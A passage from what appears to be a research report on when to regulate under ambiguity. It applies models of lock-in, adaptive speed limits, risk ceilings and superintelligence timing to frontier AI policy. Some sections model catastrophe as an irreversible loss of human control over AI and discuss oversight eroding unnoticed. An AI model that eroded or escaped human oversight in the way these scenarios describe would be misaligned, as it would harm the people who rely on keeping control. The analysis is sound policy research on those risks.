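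Greater risk has the opposite effect. When Pindyck increases the volatility from 20 to 40 percent a year, the threshold rises from $32 to almost $60. Higher volatility leaves the expected damage unchanged but makes very low and very high damage more likely, which raises the option value of waiting. A higher κ raises the expected damage, because the government calculates it from a higher growth rate.

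Asano's case for precaution depends on knowing that the policy will work and what it will cost. The threshold is proportional to the cost, so if the worst expected cost were $3.5 billion instead of $2 billion, the threshold with growth between −2 and 2 percent would be back at $32. If the policy might stop only half of the emissions, the threshold would double. Both doubts are common about AI rules, and both are reasons to delay.

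### Repeal and new evidence in Asano's model

Asano assumes that an adopted policy never expires. Suppose instead that a government could switch Pindyck's policy on and off at will, paying $80 million for each year of use, which is the annual interest on $2 billion at 4 percent. It would use the policy whenever the prevented emissions would have done more than $80 million of damage. Without ambiguity, the threshold is $16 a ton, whatever the volatility. If growth is known only to lie between −2 and 2 percent, the threshold is about $11. Ambiguity therefore still hastens adoption when the policy is reversible, but risk is no longer a reason to wait, so Pindyck's conclusion depends more on permanence than Asano's does.

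The second assumption is that the range of growth rates never narrows, however long the government watches. This is less extreme than it seems if the only evidence is the damage itself. With a volatility of 20 percent, the estimated growth rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points after 25 years of observation and 1 point after 400 years.

Ambiguity matters much more if a government can learn in another way. Suppose that damage is $20 a ton and either grows or shrinks by 2 percent a year on average, and that a free test would reveal which within a year. If damage is growing, the year's delay costs about $70 million. If it is shrinking, the test saves about $840 million, because the government avoids paying for a policy it does not yet need. A Bayesian government should wait for the test unless it puts the chance of growth above 92 percent. A maxmin government that cannot rule out that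 growth is certain adopts the policy immediately and turns down the test, because in its worst case the test brings only delay.

This weakens the argument for precaution as well as the argument for delay. Ambiguity that hastens a decision in this way does so partly by making useful evidence look worthless. The result depends on the set of priors, since a government that could rule out all priors putting the chance of growth above 90 percent would wait for the test.

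### Studying for too long and stopping too soon

The government in Asano's model never regrets its plan, because the fastest growth is always its worst case. Auster and colleagues study a person whose worst case changes as evidence arrives and who cannot bind their future self. One of their examples is the head of a biotech company trying to establish that a new drug works.

Suppose that launching a drug that works and abandoning one that does not are each worth 1, and that either mistake is worth 0. Study costs 0.01 a month. If the drug works, conclusive proof arrives at random at an average rate of 10 percent a month. If it does not, proof never arrives. This is Poisson evidence, which comes all at once or not at all. As long as none comes, the probability p that the drug works falls according to

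dp/dt = −0.1p(1 − p).

A Bayesian continues while the chance of proof in the next month, 0.1p, exceeds the cost of 0.01, and so stops when p falls to 10 percent. Starting from even odds, p takes 22 months to fall that far.

Now suppose the credible probabilities run from 20 to 80 percent. The person again updates every prior by Bayes' rule (prior-by-prior updating) and then applies the maxmin rule. If they could commit to a plan at the outset, the best one would be to study for 21 months and then give up. That plan is worth 0.79 whether or not the drug works, so its expected value is the same under every prior.

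After 21 months without proof, the credible probabilities that the drug works run from 3 to 33 percent. The cost of those months has already been spent, and the main danger now is abandoning a drug that works. The worst case for giving up is therefore the highest prior, under which the probability is now 33 percent. At that probability, more study is worth its cost, so the person continues until even the highest probability has fallen to 10 percent, which happens after 36 months.

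Someone who foresees this worries instead, at the start, that the drug does not work and 36 months of study will be largely wasted. The worst case for starting is therefore the lowest prior, under which the full study is worth 0.69 and giving up immediately is worth 0.80. But giving up for certain is not the answer either, because its worst case is the highest prior, under which it is worth only 0.20.

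The person resolves the conflict by giving up at random, at a rate that makes the outcome equally good whether or not the drug works. In this example the rate starts at 2.7 percent a month and falls to 2.1 percent over the first 15 months. If no proof arrives, they have a 30 percent chance of giving up in that period, and otherwise they continue to month 36. The strategy has a value of 0.73, which is 0.06 less than if they could commit.

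The table applies Auster and colleagues' equations to three sets of priors centred on even odds. All the figures assume that no proof arrives.

| Credible probabilities that the drug works | When the person may give up early | Chance of giving up early | Latest month of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Never | 0% | 22 |
| 33% to 67% | Months 6 to 8 | 5% | 29 |
| 20% to 80% | Months 0 to 15 | 30% | 36 |

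More ambiguity spreads out the stopping times in both directions. The highest prior takes longer to fall to 10 percent, which postpones the last possible stopping date. Starting this longer search looks worse under the lowest prior, so the person has more reason to give up early. With no limits on the credible probabilities, they would give up at a constant rate of 3.2 percent a month and never set a final date.

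Only people who predict their own behaviour stop studying too soon. A naive person, who makes the best plan at each moment and expects to follow it, always studies until the last possible date.

The random stopping also depends on the person thinking of the true odds as fixed before the coin is tossed. If they instead judge each outcome of the toss by its own worst case, randomising does not help. Auster and colleagues show that with enough ambiguity, such a person gives up at one particular set of beliefs, although they would study with beliefs slightly to either side of it. The pattern of long study and early stopping can therefore arise without a coin toss.

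Epstein and Ji's larger set of probability laws rules out this conflict. Auster and colleagues keep the smaller set of priors and treat the decision as a game between the person's present and future selves. They find that excessive study and early stopping also occur when evidence arrives gradually, as it does with the urns, so the type of evidence does not explain the difference.

Epstein and Ji's approach is more defensible as advice, for the reasons they give, but the game between selves is a more plausible description of governments, because ministers and legislatures cannot easily bind their successors. There is little direct evidence. Auster and colleagues cite a survey by Barkley-Levenson and Fox (2016), in which indecisive people also tended to be impulsive, but accept that its link to their theory is uncertain.

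The model also fits only some regulatory choices. The worst case can switch only if each action does better in a different state. In the drug example, launching is better if the drug works, and abandoning it is better if it doesn't. If one state is worse whatever the person does, the maxmin rule leads them to act like a Bayesian who gives that state its highest credible probability. A dangerous AI system is probably worse than a safe one under any policy. If so, the worst case would stay the same for a regulator choosing between release and a rule, and ambiguity would only make the regulator more cautious. The conflict is more likely when the regulator must choose between two rules, such as one for misuse and one for malfunction, and each fails if the other danger is the real one.

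### When nobody knows how much time is left

In the drug example, the option to launch or abandon lasts forever. *Timing Decisions under Model Uncertainty* (Auster and Kellner, 2023) studies a person who does better by acting later but gets nothing if they miss an unknown deadline. The main example is a start-up that can improve its product before launch but may lose the market to a competitor. A regulator is in a similar position if study improves a rule but the rule will be useless once a developer has published a model's weights.

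Suppose a rule is worth 10 today and gains 1 for each month of study. Under any single forecast, the regulator should act when the proportional gain from another month equals the chance that the deadline arrives in that month. If one expert puts that chance at 4 percent and another at 2 percent, the regulator should act after 15 months under the first forecast and after 40 months under the second.

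If the experts disagree only about how much time is left, a maxmin regulator acts at month 15. Auster and Kellner prove that, with this kind of ambiguity, a maxmin decision maker acts as soon as acting is best under at least one credible model. The payoff from acting at that moment is the same under every model, so the worst case for waiting is the model with the highest immediate chance of a deadline.

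The regulator in this example would also have chosen month 15 in advance, because the first expert always gives the higher chance. When different experts give the highest chance at different times, a regulator may act earlier than they would have chosen in advance. This can happen if two experts expect the same deadline on average but one is much less sure of it.

A small disagreement about the payoff can reverse the result. Suppose the second expert, who expects more time, also thinks the rule will be worth 1 less whenever the regulator adopts it. The second expert's model is then the worst case for acting now, and under it waiting is better until month 41. A naive regulator postpones the rule each month until then, although the first expert would put the chance of missing the deadline by that time at about 80 percent.

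A regulator that foresees this can act earlier to prevent it. Auster and Kellner find the date by working backwards. The regulator finds the last month before 41 in which acting at once is as good as waiting until 41. It then repeats the step from that month until no earlier month qualifies. With these figures, it acts between months 22 and 23. As the disagreement about the payoff shrinks to zero, this date approaches month 15, whereas the naive regulator's date stays near month 40.

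The delay also depends on which expert values the rule less. If the first expert, who expects the earlier deadline, were the one who valued it at 1 less, the regulator would act at month 16. Ambiguity about the payoff causes long delays only when the forecast with the lowest payoff from acting also makes waiting look safe.

So far the regulator has kept listening to both experts, even though each month without a deadline makes the first one look less credible. Auster and Kellner also consider a person who discards any model that explains the record much worse than the best one does. In the earlier case where the experts agree on the payoff, the regulator might drop a model once it makes the record less than three quarters as likely as the best model does. If so, it drops the first expert's forecast after about 14 months, just before it would have acted, and then waits until month 40. It delays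 on weak evidence, because 14 quiet months do little to show that the deadline is far off.

### How the location of the ambiguity sets the direction

Auster and Kellner's paper also covers a person who pays to keep waiting for a breakthrough, much like the head of the biotech company. If only the speed of the breakthrough is ambiguous, and giving up is worth the same under every model, the person gives up as soon as that is the better choice under at least one model. The drug example involves the same kind of evidence, but the payoff from giving up is ambiguous because it is lower if the drug works. Ambiguity therefore prolongs study in its later stages.

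A regulator of frontier AI usually faces ambiguity about both the danger and the rule, so theory alone cannot predict whether it will act early or late. That depends on whether the regulator's doubts are mainly about the danger or the rule, and on whether it can bind its successors.

| Model | What is ambiguous | Effect on timing | Decisive assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and Wang, waiting | The payoff from continuing | Sooner | The payoff from stopping is known |
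| Miao and Wang, acting | The payoff from stopping | Later | Ambiguity about continuing stays the same |
| Asano | The growth of damage | Sooner | The policy works at a known cost, and no evidence narrows the range |
| Pindyck | Nothing, since the odds are known | Greater risk means later adoption | The policy's cost is sunk |
| Epstein and Ji | The direction of the urn's tilt | Longer study up to a cutoff, then none | A known-odds option exists, and plans are consistent |
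| Auster and colleagues | Which of two actions is right | Some stop sooner and others later | The person cannot commit, and each action is better in a different state |
| Auster and Kellner, deadline only | The time left | As soon as any credible model favours acting | All models agree on the payoff from acting |
| Auster and Kellner, deadline and payoff | The time left and the payoff from acting | Often later | The model with the lowest payoff also expects a late deadline |

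## Theory and simulation: the cost of waiting when harm can become permanent

In the two-period AI example, a dangerous system's harm could become permanent while the regulator waited, but tests were free and always conclusive. Adding the expense of real studies, and the fact that they are often inconclusive, gives a condition for when the losses from delay exceed the value of the information.

### The chance of lock-in that a study can justify

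Suppose a system is dangerous with probability p. A rule costs K and prevents harm of D if the system is dangerous. A study costs c and has probability a of revealing whether the system is dangerous. If it reveals nothing, the regulator adopts the rule. If the system is dangerous, the harm becomes permanent during the study with probability q, and society loses D.

Adopting the rule now costs K. Studying first costs, on average,

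c + (1 − p)(1 − a)K + p[qD + (1 − q)K].

The second term is the cost of adopting an unnecessary rule after an inconclusive study. The third covers the dangerous case, in which society either loses D or pays for the rule after the study. Waiting is better only if the total is below K, which means

q < [(1 − p)aK − c] / [p(D − K)].

The numerator is the loss that the study avoids on average if nothing locks in. The denominator is the extra loss from lock-in, weighted by the probability of danger, p. A higher p raises the expected loss from waiting but not from adopting now, so a regulator who follows the maxmin rule uses the highest plausible p. For the same reason, the regulator compares the limit with the highest plausible q.

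The table uses illustrative numbers: K = 10, D = 1,000, a = 0.5 and c = 0.5.

| Highest plausible probability of danger | Waiting is better only if the chance of lock-in is below |
|---|---|
| 2% | 22% |
| 5% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 0.4% |

These limits also restrict how long a study can last. If the highest plausible probability of danger is 20 percent and a dangerous system has a 0.1 percent chance each month of its harm becoming permanent, the regulator can study for almost 18 months. If the monthly chance is 1 percent, the regulator has less than two months.

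Even a free study that always reveals the truth would raise the limit at 20 percent from 1.8 to only 4.0 percent. A study can save at most the cost of an unnecessary rule, which here is a hundredth of the harm. Raising the rule's cost, K, from 10 to 50 has a larger effect, increasing the limit to about 10 percent. The limit falls again if repealing the rule would recover part of its cost.

The most contestable number is D, the harm the *rule* would prevent. As in Asano's model, doubt about whether the rule will work is a reason to wait. If the rule prevents only a tenth of the harm, D is 100 and the limit for the 20 percent case rises to 19 percent.

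The formula also assumes that the regulator adopts the rule after an inconclusive study. If the regulator does nothing instead, the average cost of studying first at p = 20 percent is 101.5, compared with 10 for adopting the rule now, even if no harm can become permanent during the study. The regulator's response to an inconclusive result can matter more than the quality of the study.

### Learning by waiting and learning by adopting

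So far, q and a have been separate numbers, but in practice both may depend on how widely people use the system during the study. Wider use makes lock-in more likely, but it may also be the only way to discover some harms.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns at the same speed however many people use a technology. Each sector of their economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. In their numerical example, a sector should switch when

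Q_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. μ is the probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the rate at which it arrives if there will be one, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The damage is δ times Q_N, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the immediate gain from switching. The right side is the chance of becoming trapped multiplied by the total losses that follow.

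Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the probability that there will be one, according to dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ). In the example, μ starts at 20 percent, and a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average if there is going to be one. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8 percent. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back, and damages range from one to five times output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent. The table applies the formula to the two growth rates that Acemoglu and Lensman consider.

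| Growth of the new technology | First sector switches | Share after 20 years | Share after 30 years | Share after 40 years | Last sector switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Year 18 | 3% | 29% | 78% | Year 43 |
| 3.8% a year | Year 9 | 5% | 14% | 30% | Year 59 |

The faster-growing technology arrives in the first sector sooner but takes much longer to reach the last one. Damage in a trapped sector grows along with the technology, so faster growth makes it worse to be trapped. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few more years of delay hardly matter. Acemoglu and Lensman find the opposite effect when damages are smaller than the technology's output.

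These delays depend on how productive the two technologies are at the start and on the initial probability of disaster. The technologies are equally productive in year 0, so society gives up almost nothing by waiting at first. A technology that was already much better than the old one would justify earlier adoption. If the initial probability of disaster is 50 percent instead of 20 percent, the first sector switches to the slower-growing technology in about year 32 instead of year 18.

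Private firms in this model switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can always do better than leaving firms alone by temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors and letting other sectors choose freely.

*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) instead assumes that regulators discover harms only when people use AI in the real world. Faster adoption is then generally better, because it reveals the harms sooner and lets regulators respond. The working-paper version adds that the argument is stronger when adoption can be reversed. In the terms used here, Gans's argument is about raising a, and it is most convincing when q is small.

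We can use the lock-in condition to compare the two approaches. Suppose p is 20 percent and the other illustrative numbers are as before. A laboratory study that keeps the system off the market has no risk of lock-in but only a 10 percent chance of revealing the truth. On average, it saves 0.3 compared with adopting the rule at once. A study based on public release has a 50 percent chance of revealing the truth and saves 3.5 − 198q on average. Release is the better way to learn if q is below 1.6 percent, even before counting the benefits to users. If q is 3 percent, release is worse than adopting the rule at once.

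Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose an intermediate approach in which a regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a trial in a sandbox, a restricted setting for experiments. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. Taxes alone do not achieve the best outcome in their model because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe each developer's beliefs. A sandbox is useful only if it is realistic enough to reveal the harm while still containing it.

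### Speed limits when the developer knows more

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning and adds a firm that may know more than the regulator. The technology is either beneficial or harmful. In each period, the firm decides how far to scale up the technology and can never scale it back down. Evidence arrives as the scale increases and as time passes. Some evidence requires both, such as a side effect that appears only after long use on a large scale.

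The firm has a stronger incentive to scale up than society does, because it bears only part of the harm or captures an unusually large share of the gains. Suppose each unit of scale brings 1 unit of benefit if the technology is beneficial and does 3 units of harm if it is harmful, and the firm receives all the benefit but bears only a third of the harm. Ignoring what anyone might learn later, society would want to stop once the probability that the technology is harmful exceeded 25 percent, but the firm would continue until it exceeded 50 percent.

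Between those figures, the firm is optimistic enough to continue, but society would stop given the same evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, call this weak optimism. It arises naturally when risks are rare and extreme, because each period without a disaster makes the firm a little more confident. They show that under weak optimism, policies without a hard limit, such as a tax proportional to development, can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes for society.

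The regulator does not know what the firm will learn, or how quickly, so it judges each policy by the worst result that any pattern of private learning could produce. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit makes this worst result as good as possible. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own evidence. It uses that path as a cap, imposes no tax below it, and adjusts the cap as its evidence changes.

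The proof has two parts. First, no policy can guarantee a better result than the path the regulator would have chosen itself, because the firm may know nothing the regulator doesn't, and in that case this path is the best possible. Second, the cap guarantees a result at least that good, because the firm can depart from the path only by going more slowly. The firm is keener to proceed than society, so if bad news makes the firm hold back, society wants it to hold back too. In the numerical example, a firm that stops below the cap must think harm more likely than not, while society would have stopped at a 25 percent chance of harm. A tax below the cap would distort this useful response to private information.

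Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when there are finitely many levels of scale, this is the only policy that both has the guarantee and would never give a regulator reason to replace it later. It therefore avoids the conflict between present and future selves that Auster and colleagues described.

However, the worst case in this theorem concerns what the *firm* knows. The regulator and the firm begin with the same single probability that the technology is harmful. The theorem does not help a regulator choose a cap if the regulator can say only that the probability is between 2 and 50 percent. It also assumes that the regulator can measure scale and enforce an absolute limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor them.

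They are also cautious about applying the result to AI now. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not done significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling. That outcome is weak evidence about whether a pause was justified, because a gamble with a small chance of catastrophe usually turns out well even when it is a bad gamble.

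### When a cap that cannot change is useful

Governments can loosen an adaptive limit, which worries people who expect them to give in to pressure. In *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, Martimort and Guillouet (2020) study the precautionary principle, which they define as a cap that nobody can adjust for a fixed period. Their example is a four-year ban on growing genetically modified crops, which Switzerland voted for in 2017.

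In one model, each use of a risky technology adds to a running total. Once the total passes a tipping point, an irreversible catastrophe becomes more likely. If the decision-maker can tell when this happens, they make a plan and keep to it. In that case, a fixed cap does harm because it only postpones the technology's benefits.

The result changes if nobody can tell whether the tipping point has passed. The decision-maker wants to commit to low use in the future, because that makes society more likely to survive to enjoy later benefits. When the time comes, though, they prefer to use the technology more than they had planned. A cap fixed at the start can reduce this problem. Martimort and Guillouet prove that the cap is worth having when the tipping point is unlikely to come early, because decision-makers would otherwise raise their use too fast. However, they cannot adjust the cap in response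 to what they learn in the meantime.

For AI, the case for a fixed cap therefore depends on whether people would notice the point of no return. It is easy to see when a model's weights have been published. It would be much harder to tell when people had gradually lost the ability to oversee AI systems, so a fixed cap is more useful there. Martimort and Guillouet use the term "deep uncertainty" for the case where the tipping point goes unnoticed, but their decision-maker knows the probability of every possible tipping point. In this report's terms, that is risk, and ambiguity about the tipping point might change the result.

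### A risk ceiling and a development deadline

None of these models shows how much a period of delay would improve safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) simulates this for a regulator that promises to keep the risk of catastrophe in any month at or below a ceiling. The regulator also promises to meet a deadline, under which no stage of AI development may arrive more than 12 months later than it would have without regulation. The deadline represents the risk that a foreign rival could overtake a country that waited longer.

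The simulation covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A developer divides its computing power, or compute, among serving customers, making its models more capable, and safety research. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, meaning the rate at which it occurs if it has not occurred yet, is

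λ = [h(F) + k(F) dF/dt] e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best model, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term in the brackets is the danger of running the current model, which accumulates as long as that model exists. The second is the danger of moving to a stronger model, which depends on how far capability advances. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers.

Nobody knows how much a month of safety research teaches us. The regulator in Gan's model knows only a lower bound on this productivity, and a promise counts as a guarantee only if it holds at every productivity above the bound. This is close to the maxmin rule, except that the ambiguity is about how productive safety research is instead of how dangerous AI is.

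The results depend heavily on the inputs, many of which are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed ways to slow frontier development.

| Origin of the input | Input |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's judgments | The period lasts 18 months at full speed; the probability of catastrophe is then 75 percent; government caps on each company's assessed risk would cut it to about 40 percent; there are three frontier companies; a rival would need about a year to catch up |
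| Gan's assumptions | Compute doubles every six months; at full speed, 50 percent goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers; half of the danger comes from running models and half from advancing them; the 40 percent outcome corresponds to a 12-month pause at the start |
| Values fitted to these inputs | A month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard |

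Gan sets the ceiling at a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month for the three companies, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would create a hazard about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. At the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all compute goes to safety, for a total of at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If productivity is below 57 percent of the fitted value, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

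A feasible policy also has to leave some compute for capability research. Gan's solution, learn-then-replay, devotes all compute to safety research for the first 12 months. Compute quadruples in that year, so the developer can then repeat the original 18 months of capability research with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted value.

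At that minimum productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. At the fitted productivity, it is 2 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, but they lose all of it in the first two years because they receive nothing until month 30. Companies and voters seem very unlikely to accept this, whatever the five-year average.

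Better information would reduce customers' losses under the policy. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, a policy with 7.5 months of initial safety research would meet both promises, and customers would lose only 4.1 percent of five-year value. But the developer would do just enough safety research to meet the ceiling, so the probability of catastrophe would be 8 percent even at the fitted productivity. In this model, the most useful information measure would establish how much safety research reduces the danger and whether the results carry over to stronger models.

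### How far to trust the simulation

The 8 percent figure follows from the inputs and is not a forecast. If the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, with all other inputs unchanged, the figure would be just under 2 percent. Gan shows that the minimum productivities stay the same if the ceiling falls in proportion to the danger.

The ceiling also limits total risk less than it appears to. A hazard of 0.0492 in each of 30 months would produce a 77 percent probability of catastrophe. The simulated risk is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the period.

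The assumption that safety research works matters more. If safety research produces nothing, slowing down can increase the danger, since society spends longer with each dangerous model. In that case, holding capability research to 7.7 percent of compute would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and making researchers use models 21 months old would raise it by 16.8 points. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later moves through the dangerous stages faster. This result assumes that rapid advances are no more dangerous per step than slow ones, which many people who worry about a sudden catch-up would dispute.

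The simulation applies to postponing a rule as well as postponing the technology. Suppose the regulator studies the problem for 12 months while the developer continues at full speed, and only then imposes the ceiling. Gan's formula for the fastest possible learning implies that the minimum productivity for keeping both promises rises from 57 to at least 77 percent of the fitted value. The regulator could not wait much longer, because at the fitted productivity the hazard at full speed passes the ceiling in month 13. Three quarters of the total danger comes in the last three months, so a regulator watching for signs of harm would see very little during most of the time in which it could still act with little sacrifice.

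Some of the protection requires no delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving compute from customers to safety research while capability advances on its original schedule. When customers' losses are capped at about two months of average services, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent.

The main simulation leaves out competition and assumes that the developer obeys the rule. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three competing companies get through the same period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partially. Delay by a single company therefore improves safety much less than the same delay under a rule that binds all of them.

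### Counting what delay gives up

The strongest case for moving quickly is that the benefits of AI could be as large as the harms. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful launch might prevent most of these deaths. Bostrom asks what timing would give people alive today the highest life expectancy.

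The simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, they might have 1,400. Launching now would then increase life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

A regulator usually has a third choice, which is to wait until launching is safer. Let P be the probability that a launch would kill everyone, m₀ the yearly risk of death before launch (1 in 40) and m₁ the yearly risk afterwards (1 in 1,400). Differentiating life expectancy with respect to the launch date shows that people should wait as long as

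yearly fall in P > m₀(1 − P) − m₁.

The left side of the condition is the safety gained from another year of work, and the right side is approximately the chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the waiting times below, and the second column follows from the condition.

| Fall in risk each year, as a share of the remaining risk | Risk at which waiting should end | Wait if the risk is now 5% | Wait if it is now 20% | Wait if it is now 50% | Wait if it is now 80% |
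|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The table supports haste less than the 97 percent figure suggests. When the risk is high and safety work makes reasonable progress, people should wait for years, even if they care only about their own survival. Launching immediately is best when the risk is already low or when waiting would hardly reduce it. How long to wait depends on how productive safety research is, which is also the central unknown in Gan's simulation.

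Gan's figures can be used in Bostrom's model. A fall in risk of 8.3 percent a month is about 64 percent a year. If the risk starts at 75 percent, the best wait in Bostrom's model is about 3.4 years, which is longer than the 12 months Gan's deadline allows. By then the risk is 2.3 percent. The comparison is rough because the two models define risk differently, but it shows that counting the benefits of AI does not by itself rule out a long delay.

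Ambiguity makes Bostrom's results harder to use. If risk falls by 10 percent a year and its current level could be anywhere from 5 to 50 percent, the recommended wait could be anything from zero to 9.4 years. The wait also depends on the discount rate. The basic model counts a year of life a thousand years from now as much as one next year. If the risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, a discount rate of 3 percent raises the wait from 8 months to 2.6 years. But if life after a successful launch is also twice as good, launching immediately becomes best.

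The most serious objection is that Bostrom's model leaves out everyone who might be born later, although a catastrophe that killed everyone would prevent their lives too. Bostrom's earlier work showed that, if future generations count, very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the new paper as mostly favouring haste and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replies that the standpoint of existing people is only one part of a plausible view, and not one to endorse all things considered.

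Existing people would also disagree among themselves about when to launch. Bostrom points out that people who are old or seriously ill have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and healthy. Choosing a single best date for the whole population hides this conflict.

In the lock-in condition, Bostrom's argument increases K, the loss from adopting the rule. If K includes the lives lost because new medicine arrives later, it may be much larger than compliance costs alone, and a study that might show the rule to be unnecessary becomes more valuable. If K exceeds pD, the rule is not worth adopting even without a study. But a study that holds back the technology would also delay the medicine, so the argument supports postponing a rule more than it supports postponing a release. It is also weaker against rules that exempt medical uses.

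Bostrom and Gan also disagree about when to slow down. Bostrom often finds it best to move quickly until highly capable AI exists, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, because researchers can learn most from the system they intend to deploy. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause is most useful at the very start. If safety research becomes three times as productive along the way and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to begin the pause moves to month 9. Even then, the later pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by only 3 percentage points more than a pause at the start. A late pause also requires someone to stop a race at its most intense stage, and neither model includes this difficulty.

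Finally, Bostrom adds safety tests with uncertain results. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk, so the tests can be used to separate terrible systems from passable ones but can rarely be used to distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working if it keeps failing, instead of launching on a fixed date. The tests are worth having only if the people in charge are willing and able to change their decision based on the results.

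## Experiments: do people facing ambiguity wait and pay for information?

The models so far assume that people notice what they could learn and use the evidence correctly. Experiments with real money cast doubt on both assumptions.

### Free evidence that people turned down

Trautmann and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Shunning uncertainty*, gave students at Tilburg University a version of Ellsberg's choice in which the option with unknown odds could be the better one. Each student filled two bags with poker chips. The known bag held five red and five black. To fill the unknown bag, the student drew ten chips blindfolded from a box containing 50 of each colour. The student then chose a bag and bet on the colour of a chip drawn from it, for a prize of €10.

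For a single bet the two bags are equally good, and 7 of 31 students chose the unknown one. Other students had to bet twice on the same bag, putting the first chip back before the second draw. If the first chip from the unknown bag is red, the bag probably holds more red chips than black, so a second bet on red wins 54.5 percent of the time with ten chips in each bag and 62 percent with four. Choosing the unknown bag therefore raises expected winnings over the two bets from €10 to €10.45 with ten chips and to €11.20 with four. Even so, only 13 of 33 students chose it with ten chips and 10 of 35 with four, or 34 percent overall.

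Ambiguity aversion could explain this. Someone who values the first bet on the unknown bag at €4 instead of €5 gives up €1 by choosing it, more than the €0.45 they can expect to gain from learning. But then the larger gain in the four-chip version should have attracted more people, and it didn't, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect. Of the 23 students who chose the unknown bag, 9 later bet against the evidence. Epstein and Ji cite the experiment as a case of people refusing to learn even though learning had no visible cost. Their model can account for the refusals but not for the bets against the evidence, because a person in it never misreads the signal.

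Strictly speaking, the students faced risk rather than ambiguity, because they knew how they had filled the bag and could in principle have calculated the odds of every mixture.

Perhaps they overlooked the chance to learn. To check, Trautmann and Zeckhauser had 47 students draw a chip from each bag and guess the contents before betting. Thirty still chose the known bag, including 23 of the 35 who had correctly judged that the unknown bag probably held more of the colour they had drawn. Some explained that drawing a red chip proved only that the unknown bag held at least one, whereas the known bag certainly held five. This is worst-case reasoning that treats almost every mixture as credible.

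More students chose the unknown bag when a single draw would reveal what it held. In another task, the unknown bag held either two red marbles or two black ones, so the first draw revealed the color of both. Of 32 students, 24 chose it over a bag with one marble of each color. The same students then did the four-chip task, and only 10 chose the unknown bag. Most of those who had seen the value of a decisive draw did not apply the idea to a draw that was only partly informative, as most evidence about AI systems is.

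### Waiting when the opportunity may disappear

*Willingness to Wait Under Risk and Ambiguity* (Della Seta, Gryglewicz and Kort, 2013) measured how long people wait, which the bag experiments do not. In the experiment, 76 Tilburg students decided when to invest in a project that cost €10. Its value started at €9.80 and grew by about 3 percent a second. A student who invested received its value minus the cost, but the opportunity could vanish first, at either a slow or a fast rate. The longer it survived, the more likely the slow rate was. The students played 30 rounds and were paid for one chosen at random. They earned €9.10 on average, including €5 for turning up.

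| Group | Students | Chance per second that the opportunity vanishes | Odds that the fast rate applies | Average value at investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known odds | 18 | 5% or 10% | 50% | €13.61 |
| Greater risk | 18 | 4% or 11% | 50% | €15.48 |
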